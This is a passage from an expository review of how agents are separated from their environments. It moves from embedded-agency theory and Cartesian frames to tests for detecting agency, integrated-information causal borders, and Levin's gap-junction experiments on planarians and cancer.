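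To ensure that the mixture includes universes with such agents in them, Meulemans and colleagues use an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Other researchers introduced reflective oracles in 2015, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Such a program could ask whether its own chance of returning 1 is above one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering this question with a fair coin toss, so the program returns 1 exactly half the time. Meulemans and colleagues extend this method to universes, and also construct a new oracle that answers questions about the mixture's own predictions.

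They prove that their new oracle exists, though not that there is only one. With either oracle, a universe that contains suitable agents of this kind is one of the universes those agents consider. The agents' predictions therefore become accurate with probability 1, including predictions about themselves and each other. Agents can plan without limit using the reflective oracle, but with the new one they can plan only approximately, over a limited but growing number of steps.

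The agents can also cooperate where AIXI-like agents would not. Suppose two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. An agent that thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, whatever it does itself, expects 3p from cooperating and 3p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. An agent that is 90% sure the other will make the same choice it does expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.3 from defecting, so it cooperates.

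But accurate predictions don't guarantee good choices, for much the same reason as in the five-and-ten problem. Meulemans and colleagues require the mixture to give every action some probability, which avoids dividing zero by zero. This is easy to arrange, for instance by including a universe in which everything is random. The requirement makes the predicted results of untried actions well defined, but it doesn't make them reasonable. An agent might believe that any departure from its usual behaviour would be a catastrophe, and so never try one and find out that it was wrong.

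Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any set of deterministic strategies, however bad, there are beliefs under which each agent is doing the best it can and never sees anything that contradicts them. They conclude that agents need to explore. They also show that an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to reach the strategy that is best according to its own beliefs.

### How much of the boundary is left

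Both repairs keep the interface between agent and environment, and in this respect they are as Cartesian as the can-collecting robot. The history is still an alternating sequence of actions and percepts, and the designer still decides which is which. Neither agent could discover that part of what it treats as its environment is part of itself.

When an agent is part of the world it acts on, the two are no longer independent across the interface between them. Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that also predicts its own actions, keeps its beliefs about its own program separate from its beliefs about the environment's program, so the full history of actions and percepts is a Markov blanket between the two programs. This fails if the prior weights link the programs. If the environment contains a copy of the agent, learning how the agent works also reveals how the copy will behave in situations that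 neither has yet met.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that a preference for short programs always creates such links. Two copies of a 1,000-bit program take little more than 1,000 bits to describe together, so a universe containing both copies gets far more weight than it would if agent and environment had to be described separately. There is no upper limit on how strong the link can be for particular pairs of agent and environment.

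The anvil problem is only partly solved. Joint AIXI can consider programs in which a falling anvil changes its later actions. But it still plans by taking a maximum over every later action, as if the anvil will not affect its choices. Meulemans and colleagues' agent does the same when its planning horizon is unlimited. Their agents with a limited horizon use the self-model to predict what they will do beyond it, so they could in principle foresee that a crushed computer will not choose well. They would still need evidence about what damage does, preferably from damage they could survive.

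Both repairs assume unlimited computing power, so neither makes the agent smaller than its world. Wyeth and Hutter raise this assumption as the main objection to earlier agents built on reflective oracles, and say it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat self-improvement. The repairs therefore leave the problems of robust delegation and subsystem alignment largely unaddressed.

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring made a more radical proposal that removes the interface. In its most extreme form, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the computer that runs its universe, and the universe can overwrite those bits like any others. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions. Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring measure an agent's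 intelligence by imagining a superintelligent designer who looks at the universe from outside and selects an agent to place in it. Someone outside the universe therefore still chooses how to divide agent from world, and Garrabrant's later work on Cartesian frames starts from that choice.

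## Is the boundary found in the world or chosen by the observer?

A Cartesian frame is a table showing one way to divide a set of possible worlds between an agent and its environment. The same set of worlds can have many frames, so *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* presents a frame as a way of thinking about the world rather than a basic feature of it. Other researchers have looked for tests that would find agents without assuming where they are.

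### Umbrellas and forecasts

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, builds a frame over a set of possible worlds, W, from three parts:

- A, the set of options open to the agent
- E, the set of states the environment could be in
- a function that takes an option a and a state e and gives the resulting world, a · e, in W.

A frame has no built-in sensors, motors or time steps. An option can be a single act or a complete plan for a lifetime.

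Suppose a person can take an umbrella or leave it at home, and the weather can be rain or sun. The frame has two rows and two columns:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Take it** | umbrella in the rain | umbrella in the sun |
| **Leave it** | no umbrella in the rain | no umbrella in the sun |

An agent can ensure something if at least one row makes it true in every column. In symbols, it can ensure that the world is in a set S if there is some a such that a · e is in S for every e. It can prevent something if at least one row makes it false in every column. It controls whatever it can both ensure and prevent. Here the person controls whether they have an umbrella. They can't ensure that they have one exactly when it rains, because taking it fails in the sun and leaving it fails in the rain.

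Now suppose the person owns a phone whose forecasts are never wrong, and we count the phone as part of the agent. Person and phone together have four policies:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Always take it** | umbrella | umbrella |
| **Never take it** | no umbrella | no umbrella |
| **Take it only in rain** | umbrella | no umbrella |
| **Take it only in sun** | no umbrella | umbrella |

The third policy ensures that the person has an umbrella exactly when it rains, and the fourth prevents that match. The larger agent therefore controls something that the person alone does not. Garrabrant gets the same table by letting the agent see the weather before choosing.

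Some of this extra power comes from assuming that the phone is never wrong. If we leave the phone in the environment and allow for mistakes, the environment has four states, because either forecast can come with either kind of weather. The person can still choose to take the umbrella only when the phone forecasts rain, but this fails whenever the forecast is wrong, so no row ensures a match.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* doesn't treat either pair of policies as more basic. You can start from "always" and "never" and build "only in rain" and "only in sun" by switching between them according to the weather, or start from the second pair and build the first in the same way.

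Garrabrant also defines observation in terms of options. An agent can observe whether something is true if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches the first when the thing is true and the second when it is false. The agent that includes the phone can observe whether it is raining, but the person alone can't. It follows that an agent can't observe anything it controls. To observe whether they have an umbrella, the person would need an option that leaves the umbrella at home if they have it and takes it if they don't, which is impossible.

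So moving the boundary can turn an input into an output. If we drew the agent's boundary to include the weather, the agent could bring about any of the four worlds. It would then control the rain and could no longer observe it.

Garrabrant also compares frames by looking for a translation, called a morphism, that maps each of the first agent's options to one of the second's, and each state of the second agent's environment back to a state of the first's, so that the resulting worlds agree. There is a translation from the person alone to the person with the phone, because the larger agent can also choose to always take the umbrella or never take it. There is none in the other direction, because the person alone has no option equivalent to "only in rain". The larger agent is therefore strictly stronger.

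A later paper with the same title, by Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), applies this framework to agents within agents. A sales department can be a subagent of a corporation, and a personal assistant can be a subagent of both. A person who has made a commitment can be a subagent of their earlier self, since the commitment removes some options.

None of this shows which side of the table is the agent. Swapping the rows and columns gives another valid frame, in which the weather is the agent and can ensure rain whatever the person does. Garrabrant starts by assuming that an agent is free to choose among its options, so we can use frames to work out what follows from a division between agent and environment, but not to decide whether to make it.

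### Dividing space and dividing possibilities

In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant distinguishes two ways of drawing a line around an agent. His "boundary" divides the objects in the world, such as atoms, into those inside the agent and those outside. A "frame" divides the possible states of the world into a part the agent determines and a part the environment determines.

Although every boundary gives a frame, some frames have no boundary in space. Suppose there are two switches, each up or down. A boundary around the left switch gives a frame in which the agent settles the left switch and the environment settles the right one. In another frame, the agent settles whether the switches match and the environment settles whether the left one is up. This division works just as well, because each pair of answers picks out exactly one of the four possible states. But no boundary gives this frame,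 because no set of switches corresponds to "whether they match".

Garrabrant prefers frames because he wants to describe genes, ideas and algorithms as well as bodies. If two robots run the same program, no surface encloses only that program, but a frame can treat the program's choice as a single choice that determines what both robots do. He also thinks that starting from a list of objects leaves out much of the problem, since somebody has already divided the world into those objects.

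In his frames, the agent and environment may overlap in a shared boundary, provided that once the boundary's state is fixed, each side can vary without restricting the other. This condition resembles a Markov blanket, except that it concerns which combinations of states are possible, not how probable they are.

Critch replied that he wanted to use "boundary" more broadly, because social boundaries often don't follow physical objects either. He suggested "partition" for a division of objects and "factorization" for a division of possibilities. Garrabrant agreed, and said he intended his own wording only for that post. He added that his earlier project had largely been a search for the one true way to factor the world, but he now thought things would not be so simple.

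### Does a choice of frame make agency arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues argue that an observer's choices affect whether something is an agent at all, as well as where it ends. They go through the four properties in their definition of agency and find that each requires a decision beforehand:

| Property | What someone must decide first |
|---|---|
| It has a boundary | what to count as inside |
| It is the source of its actions | which variables to include in the causal model |
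| It has a goal | what makes a goal meaningful |
| It adapts its actions to what it senses | which changes in behaviour count as adapting |

A wrecking ball that knocks over a wall illustrates the second property. We could describe falling over as something the wall does, but it seems better to trace the action to the ball and its operator. For goals, Abel and colleagues cite a result from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, so behaviour alone can't identify a goal. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change.

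Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on a reference frame made up of these four decisions, which they call arbitrary. Their argument supports dependence better than arbitrariness. Velocity also depends on a frame, since a seated passenger is still relative to the train but moving relative to the platform. But choosing a frame fixes the velocity, and a simple rule converts it to the velocity in another frame. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency. They present their case as philosophical and leave the formal definition of a frame, and the proof, to later work.

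To show that the choice of frame is arbitrary, Abel and colleagues would need to show that no frame is better than another. If we say that a working thermostat wants 20 degrees, we can predict that it will turn on the heater when someone opens a window in winter. Saying the same of a broken thermostat predicts nothing that "its output is stuck at 20" doesn't, so the description in terms of goals is more useful for the working one. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible way to choose a frame.

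Under this standard, the choice of boundary depends on what we want to predict, but it isn't arbitrary. Counting a blind person's stick as part of the person helps us predict where they will step, but not what they will do if someone takes the stick away.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that if agency depends on the frame, it is a property of the perspective rather than the system, and so can't be objective. This is a good objection to arbitrary frames, but not to frames in general. What the person with the phone can ensure depends on the frame, but once the frame is fixed, it is a fact about the person, the phone and the weather, and an observer can be wrong about it.

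Kagan and colleagues instead classify systems by how they process information. In Class I systems, the output is a scaled copy of the input plus noise. Class II systems transform the input in a fixed way and can have memory. In Class III systems, the transformation itself changes with the system's own activity. They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all Class III systems are.

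Their examples suggest that this doesn't remove the observer's choice. They put classical on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch a heater fully on or off, in Class II. The difference might be that the second kind remembers whether the heater is already on, but someone has to decide whether that memory belongs to the thermostat or to the heater. If we drew the boundary around both a thermostat and the engineer who keeps improving it, the combined system would be in Class III.

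### A mouse on ice

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

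Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It decides to go left or right (D), which affects where it ends up (X), which affects whether it gets the cheese (U):

D → X → U.

The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7. An experimenter can change p or q and see whether the mouse's choice changes:

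| Set-up | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Ice usually reverses the choice (p = 0.25) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Ice makes the direction random (p = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mouse has to know about the change, so Kenton and colleagues imagine running many trials and measuring its behaviour once it has stopped learning. A mouse that wants cheese will then go left in the second and third set-ups. Moving the cheese in a single trial, after the mouse has settled on a rule, would show nothing.

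To record these results, they add a "mechanism" variable for each of the three original variables: the mouse's decision rule for D, the slipperiness for X, and the placement of the cheese for U. Changing the slipperiness or the cheese's placement changes the decision rule, so arrows run from those two mechanisms to the mechanism for D. These arrows point in the opposite direction to D → X → U because the mouse chooses according to what will happen later.

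Two more experiments distinguish the mouse's decision from its goal. In one, the ice makes the direction random, so the mouse's choice makes no difference. The mouse then stops responding when the cheese moves, which shows that it was responding because of what its choice could achieve, so D is a decision. In the other, the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops responding to how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. The method therefore labels U, not X, as the mouse's goal.

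An ordinary thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They also say that a program trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training stops, although the training process is. By this test, an agent may therefore include people and events from the distant past.

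The method is also guaranteed to give a correct answer only under strong assumptions. Agents must make the best choice in every situation, including those the experimenter creates, and real mice don't do this. Each agent's decisions must also be connected through its goals. If a person makes two decisions that serve unrelated goals, no experiment of this kind can distinguish that person from two people who make one decision each, so the method would count two agents.

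Kenton and colleagues' method doesn't draw a complete boundary between agent and environment. In their mouse example, it identifies the mouse's decision but treats the mouse's position as an ordinary variable, like the weather, and leaves open whether the whiskers and paws belong to the agent. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter measures, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in a passage that Abel and colleagues quote.

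*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that the result of Kenton and colleagues' method also depends on how the modeller draws the causal model. Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism, so you can draw essentially the same model with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent only in the version that has them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids this by using only ordinary causal graphs, but someone still has to choose what goes into the graph.

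Even so, the experiments test something real. With the variables fixed, the mouse either changes direction or doesn't, whatever the experimenter expects.

### Causal borders

Larissa Albantakis and her co-workers try to avoid assuming a boundary by comparing every possible one. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) starts from the observation that physical laws do not distinguish between an agent and its environment. To find a distinction, it uses integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness. In this theory, Φ measures how strongly the parts of a system constrain one another.

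In a system of three lamps that update once a second, lamps 1 and 2 copy each other, and lamp 3 copies lamp 1. If we cut the links between lamps 1 and 2 and feed each of them random signals instead, the state of one no longer constrains the next state of the other, so the pair is integrated and its Φ is above zero. The set of all three lamps is not integrated, because lamp 3 has no effect on the others. A set is integrated only if every part both constrains other parts and is constrained by them.

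*Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) explains that, for a larger set, researchers look for the cut that least affects the system's causal constraints. If even this cut removes some of them, the set is more than a collection of independent parts. Researchers then compare the possible sets to find any whose Φ is a local maximum, which means roughly that adding or removing elements would make the set less integrated. A causal border lies around each such set.

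Researchers have to intervene on a system to measure how its elements influence one another. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* notes that a system left alone may never visit some of its possible states, so watching it can miss part of how it works. *Causal Composition* gives the example of a three-element "agent" and a one-element environment that together cycle through all sixteen possible states. Relabelling the states preserves the cycle but can change which elements influence which, so the cycle alone doesn't show where the agent is.

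*A Tale of Two Animats* applies the method to an animat, a simulated creature with a small network for a brain. A smaller set of elements within the brain forms an integrated system, but the whole brain does not. *When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) describes a related simulation in which the sensors receive signals only from the outside world and the motors send none back to the brain, so neither could belong to an integrated set within the brain. Causal borders therefore tend to lie further in than Friston's, because he counts the sensory and active states as part of the thing.

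Juel and colleagues also measured how far an animat's actions had internal causes. Their animats evolved for 30,000 generations to catch some falling blocks and avoid others, using at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements. In one case, a sensor and a hidden element together caused a motor to stay off, so the cause was partly external and partly internal. When the researchers traced causes back over fifteen steps, animats that had evolved on harder tasks, which needed more memory, differed clearly from those that had evolved on the easiest one. The method is careful, but it counts sensors as external, so its results depend on a boundary that the researchers chose.

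*Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* makes the strongest claim that boundaries exist in the world. It describes integrated information as independent of the observer, more like charge or spin than like position or velocity, which vary with the frame of reference. If this is right, Abel and colleagues are wrong about the boundary, at least for integrated systems.

But someone has to list the elements before calculating Φ. A model could treat a neuron as one on/off element or as thousands of interacting molecules, and the two models might have different borders. You could apply the same rule again and choose the description with the highest Φ, but you would still need to decide which descriptions to compare. The border could also depend on whether the model includes the environment. If it included the falling block, the motors would affect the sensors by moving the animat,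 so an integrated set might extend into the world.

The number of calculations also grows quickly with the number of elements. Eight elements form 255 possible sets, and thirty form more than a billion, each of which can be cut in many ways. *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (2017) finds causal borders in a model of the fission yeast cell cycle, but the model is a network of on/off variables, so the borders it contains do not establish where a yeast cell ends. The paper says that the approach still needs validation.

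### What follows from a fixed interface

Another approach is to let someone choose the boundary and then ask how much the choice settles. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, begin by fixing an interface, which consists of a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations. They then define three models:

- The environment model predicts observations for any future sequence of actions.
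- The agent model predicts actions for any future sequence of observations.
- The joint model predicts the actions and observations that the two will actually produce together.

Each of the three models groups together histories that lead to the same predictions, much as a causal blanket does, and keeps only the information needed for prediction. Once the interface and the behaviour on both sides are fixed, each model is unique, but the three can differ greatly in size.

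In their example, the environment contains a hidden coin, which the agent can toss again or leave as it is. After either action, the agent gets a noisy reading. If each reading is right 80% of the time, one reading of heads makes heads 80% likely. A second reading of heads without a new toss makes it about 94% likely, and a third about 98%. Every further reading can change the probability again, so the environment model needs infinitely many states to cover every possible sequence of actions.

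Now suppose the agent always tosses the coin again after leaving it alone once or twice. Long runs of readings no longer happen, and the joint model needs only five states. An environment model limited to the actions this agent might take needs six states, five for the situations that can arise and one for anything the agent never does.

Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint model always determines this limited environment model and a limited agent model, but doesn't in general determine the full environment model. Someone who only watches the agent and the coin together could predict them perfectly and still not know what would happen if the agent left the coin alone ten times. This is a reason to prefer experiments like those with the mouse, because the definition of an agent used there depends on what a system would do in circumstances that might never arise by themselves.

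Many results follow once an interface is fixed, but they can't justify the choice of interface. The joint model treats each action and observation as a pair, so swapping the two names would leave its predictions unchanged. It can describe the whole interaction perfectly without showing which side is the agent.

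## How do gap junctions join cells into a larger agent, and what is the evidence?

The interface between agent and environment stayed fixed in the hidden coin example, but a living cell can change its interface within minutes by opening or closing the gap junctions that connect it to its neighbours. In Michael Levin's account, this is how a cell joins or leaves a larger agent.

### From one interior to the next

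Two neighbouring cells each contribute half of a gap junction, and each half is a ring of proteins around a pore. Vertebrates build each ring from six proteins called connexins, while flatworms use a different family called innexins. The two halves join to form a continuous channel. Ions, sugars and many of the small molecules that carry signals inside a cell can pass through it, but DNA and most proteins are too big.

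A cell can make more gap junctions or break them down, and a rise in its calcium or acidity can close the ones it has. Some gap junctions also respond to voltage. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues, 2015) compares these voltage-sensitive junctions to transistors, because one electrical signal can determine whether others get through.

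Open gap junctions complicate Friston's picture of the cell, in which the surroundings can affect the inner chemistry only through the membrane's surface. Ions can flow through the junctions directly from a neighbour's interior, which is part of the cell's surroundings. Under Friston's rules, the membrane surface is then not a complete Markov blanket unless the modeller includes the junctions in it.

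All cells, not only nerve cells, have a voltage. Pumps and channels in the membrane move ions in and out, and usually leave the inside tens of millivolts (mV) more negative than the outside. *The interplay between genetic and bioelectrical signaling permits a spatial regionalisation* defines the resting voltage as the voltage at which the total current is zero. A cell depolarises when its inside becomes less negative and hyperpolarises when its inside becomes more negative.

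Specialised cells tend to have strongly negative voltages, while those of embryonic, stem and tumour cells are closer to zero. *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression* (2022) gives −60 mV for normal cells from the lining of the human breast and −13 mV for breast cancer cells taken from patients. These figures alone don't show whether voltage affects how cells develop or only reflects it.

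Experiments suggest that it can be a cause. Frogs don't normally regrow a lost leg, but Physics Today's *Bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure* describes tadpoles that did so after researchers changed the voltage at the wound. The new legs had working muscles, nerves and toes. The change in voltage contained no information about how to build these parts, but it triggered growth that the cells were already able to carry out.

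### Two coupled cells

Suppose one cell would rest at −70 mV by itself and its neighbour at −30 mV. Call these separate voltages E1 and E2, and the voltages after the cells join V1 and V2. Let g be the leak conductance, which is how easily current crosses each cell's membrane, and G the conductance of the junction. At rest, the currents into and out of each cell cancel:

g × (V1 − E1) + G × (V1 − V2) = 0

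g × (V2 − E2) + G × (V2 − V1) = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

V1 − V2 = (E1 − E2) / (1 + 2G/g).

The original 40 mV difference therefore shrinks to 40 / (1 + 2G/g) mV. The last two columns below show how the first cell's voltage changes if a change in the surroundings raises either cell's separate voltage by 10 mV.

| G/g | Voltages once joined (mV) | Difference (mV) | Effect on first cell of a change at first cell (mV) | Effect on first cell of a change at neighbour (mV) |
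|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −70 and −30 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | −56.7 and −43.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | −51.0 and −49.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

With strong coupling, the first cell's voltage responds almost equally to a change in its own surroundings and a change in its neighbour's. A 10 mV change at the first cell has exactly the same effect on that cell's voltage as an 11 mV change at its neighbour, so a mechanism inside the cell that responds only to voltage could not distinguish the two.

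In a long row of such cells, coupling also determines how far a disturbance spreads. If G/g is 1, a steady change in voltage falls to 38% of its size with each further cell, so less than 1% is left five cells away. If G/g is 10, it falls to 73% with each further cell, and about a fifth is left five cells away. A signal's reach grows smoothly with G/g, with no threshold at which the row becomes a single unit.

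A voltage-sensitive junction can produce a sharper change. Suppose the junction has G/g = 10 when the cells' voltages differ by less than 20 mV and closes completely when they differ by more. If the cells start out joined, the difference is 1.9 mV and the junction stays open, but if they start out separate, the difference is 40 mV and it stays closed. So the same two cells in the same surroundings can be joined or separate, depending on their history.

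The calculation shows how cells come to share information, but showing that they share goals takes a further argument. Two buckets joined by a pipe also settle at nearly the same level, and we wouldn't call them an agent.

### The cognitive light cone

In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, Levin (2019) makes that argument by defining an individual in terms of the goals it can pursue. He means goals in the engineer's sense, where a feedback system compares the present state with a set point and acts to reduce the difference. The self is made up of the parts that work together towards such a goal.

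By this standard, tissues have goals that single cells lack. When experimenters put a tadpole's eyes and jaws in the wrong places, these organs move along unusual paths and mostly stop once they form a normal frog face. A salamander's tail grafted to its flank slowly turns into a limb. A developing kidney tubule is normally about ten cells around, but if the cells are abnormally large, one cell can bend around itself to make a tubule of the same diameter. A single cell could not have the arrangement of a face as its set point, so Levin assigns the goal to the group.

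He measures an individual's reach by its cognitive light cone, the most distant events in space and time that it can measure and try to affect. A tick senses and acts only right next to itself and has little memory. A dog remembers a good deal, but you can't make it care about what will happen two weeks from now or several miles away. People can remember for up to a century and plan decades ahead, and some worry about what will eventually happen to the Sun.

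The last example shows that a light cone can extend beyond the body, because a person's concerns can include the Sun, which is not part of the person. Levin's account therefore has two boundaries, one around the parts that work towards a goal and one around the events that the goal can concern. Only the first marks where an agent ends, and we must know the goal before we can find it. Levin acknowledges that identifying goals takes difficult experimental work.

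Gap junctions enlarge both boundaries. A cell deep in a tissue receives filtered information about events at the surface, and coupled cells act on the same information, so they can correct errors too large for any one of them to detect. Levin treats gap junctions as one of several mechanisms. Bacteria in a film coordinate through waves of ions in the surrounding fluid, and slime moulds can fuse. A slime mould that has learned to cross a salty bridge for food stores the salt in its body as its memory. It can pass on what it has learned by fusing with an untrained slime mould.

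Levin also holds that selves can contain other selves, so a cell, an organ and an animal can each be a self at the same time. He contrasts this with integrated information theory, which he takes to allow only one self in each system. A cell within an organ keeps its own self only to the extent that it limits the information it receives from its neighbours.

Too much sharing therefore destroys the larger self as well as the smaller ones. Levin writes that if all the cells become alike, they form a homogeneous soup that can't process information in distinct layers. In the two-cell example, if a tissue used the 40 mV difference to distinguish its front from its back, coupling at G/g = 10 would leave less than 2 mV of that difference. A larger self needs an intermediate amount of coupling, though Levin doesn't say how much.

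### Worms with two heads

Most experiments on how gap junctions affect a whole body use planarians, flatworms that can regrow from small pieces. A piece from the middle of the worm has two wounds and normally grows a head at one and a tail at the other. Nogi and Levin (2005) reasoned that each wound needs information about the rest of the piece, since a wound can safely grow a head if it receives a signal that the other end has a tail. They proposed that the signal travels through gap junctions. According to *Innexins*, when they blocked the junctions with a drug called heptanol, some worms lost their tails and others grew a second head in place of the tail.

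Drugs can have side effects, so genetic evidence is useful. Oviedo, Morokuma and colleagues (2009), in *Long-range Neural and Gap Junction Protein-mediated Cues Control Polarity During Planarian Regeneration*, linked the result to three particular innexins and found that reducing the activity of innexin genes also produced worms with two heads. Collins, Garcia and O'Gara (2012), working outside Levin's laboratory, reported in *The Gap Junction Blocker Octanol Induces Bipolar Head Regeneration* that a segmented worm, only distantly related to planarians, also grew a head at each end.

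Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) did the most detailed study, *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*. They cut the heads and tails off genetically identical *Dugesia japonica* worms and kept the middle pieces for three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions. Then they moved the pieces to plain water and examined them 21 days after the cut. Of nearly 600 pieces, 25% had grown two heads, 72% looked normal and about 3% had an irregular shape with no eyes.

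They then cut the regrown worms again:

| Worms they cut | Treatment after the new cut | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-headed | plain water | all 100 regrew two heads |
| Normal-looking | plain water | 23% of 155 grew two heads |
| Normal-looking | octanol again | 24.5% of 439 grew two heads |
| Two-headed | solvent only, as a control | all 102 regrew two heads |
| Two-headed | a hyperpolarising drug | 34% of 102 grew one head |
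| Normal-looking | a hyperpolarising drug | 1% of 100 grew two heads |

Octanol leaves the worms within a day, and some of the new cuts came eight weeks later, so the drug was no longer acting. Untreated pieces of this size never grow two heads in water. Briefly blocking the gap junctions had therefore changed what the worms would build after a later injury, even in normal-looking worms that most researchers would have counted as unaffected.

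Durant and colleagues looked for where the worms stored this change. The normal-looking worms had normal tissues, a normal distribution of stem cells, and normal activity in the head and tail genes the researchers checked. But in worms that later grew two heads, the tail's voltage had been less negative than in untreated worms and closer to that of a head. The voltage-sensitive dye reached at most about 50 micrometres into the worm, so it showed the state of only the outer tissues. The measurements also focused on worms that later grew two heads, so they don't show whether the roughly three-quarters that regrew one head had the same voltage pattern.

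The results in the last two rows of the table are better evidence that voltage matters, because the experimenters changed the voltage and the outcome changed. The worms that went back to one head kept growing one head through at least four more rounds of cutting. The drug blocks a pump that moves potassium and acid, so a change in acidity might have caused the results instead. But *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* (2016) reports that depolarising worms through their chloride channels also gives them two heads, and voltage is a simpler explanation of both results. About two-thirds of the two-headed worms didn't go back to one head, though, so either the drug changed their voltage too little or the worms also store the pattern in some other way.

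### Heads shaped like another species'

Emmons-Bell and colleagues used a different planarian, *Girardia dorotocephala*, which has a pointed head with two long flaps. They cut out pieces from near the tail, kept them in octanol for three days and let them regrow in water for seven more. Some of the more than 243 worms grew the usual head. Others grew a rounded head like that of *Schmidtea mediterranea* or a triangular one like that of *D. japonica*, and a few grew a thick-necked head with cat-like flaps, like that of *Polycelis felina*. These three species separated from *G. dorotocephala* at least 100 million years ago.

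The controls were good. Pieces in plain water always grew the usual head, as did pieces in hexanol, an alcohol similar to octanol that doesn't block gap junctions effectively. Uncut worms kept in octanol didn't change shape. The altered worms' brains and distribution of stem cells also resembled those of the other species, though the team couldn't check this for the cat-like worms because it had no living *P. felina*.

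Their measurements of head shape support the comparison with other species less evenly. The team marked matching points on each head and calculated the distance between average shapes, where a smaller number means a closer match:

| Altered heads | From the species they resemble | From adult *G. dorotocephala* | From *G. dorotocephala* regrown in water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-like | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
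| Triangular | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Rounded | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Emmons-Bell and colleagues emphasize the comparison with adult worms, in which each altered head is closer to the other species. But the altered heads were only ten days old, so worms that regrew in water for ten days are arguably a fairer comparison. In that comparison, only the cat-like heads are clearly closer to the other species, and the team measured just five of them. Blocking gap junctions did change the heads, but the claim that it selects the shapes of particular species depends partly on how people classified the heads by eye.

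The altered heads also returned to the usual shape over the next few weeks, without any new injury, the rounded ones passing through the triangular shape on the way. This looks like the correction of an error, which Levin's definition of a goal requires. In *D. japonica* the second head is permanent, and Levin would say the treatment changed the set point itself. Because the account fits both outcomes, it is hard to test unless someone can read the set point before seeing what the worm does. The voltage dye is a first attempt at this. It showed more regions with distinct voltages in the altered *G. dorotocephala* than in untreated worms, but the pattern did not simply match the shape of the head.

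### Cancer as a smaller self

Levin uses cancer as an example of what happens when a cell leaves the larger agent. In his account, a cell that shuts its gap junctions can no longer measure distant events or take part in decisions about the whole organ. The boundary of its self shrinks to its own surface, and the rest of the body becomes an environment to exploit. The cell then divides and moves wherever conditions are best, as its single-celled ancestors did.

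Levin argues that cancer cells are no more selfish than healthy ones. A healthy cell also works only for itself, but that self is the whole body. In cancer, the self also shrinks in time. Healthy tissue maintains a body for decades, often far longer than any of its cells live, whereas a tumour may kill its host, and itself, within a year. Teratomas are one intermediate case. These tumours can contain teeth and hair, so their cells cooperate on a larger scale than a single cell but don't build a working body.

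If this account is right, cancer should be able to arise from broken communication between cells, not only from mutations in single cells, and restoring communication should be able to suppress it. Doctors might then treat some tumours by reconnecting their cells to the body instead of killing them. Levin cites long-standing evidence that embryonic or regenerating tissue can return cancer cells to normal development.

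Several experiments on tadpoles of the frog *Xenopus laevis* bear on the prediction. In one that Levin cites as confirmation, researchers depolarised a particular group of cells in genetically normal tadpoles, and normal pigment cells elsewhere became invasive, like melanoma cells. Either all the pigment cells in a tadpole changed or none did, which Levin takes as a sign that the cells decide as a unit.

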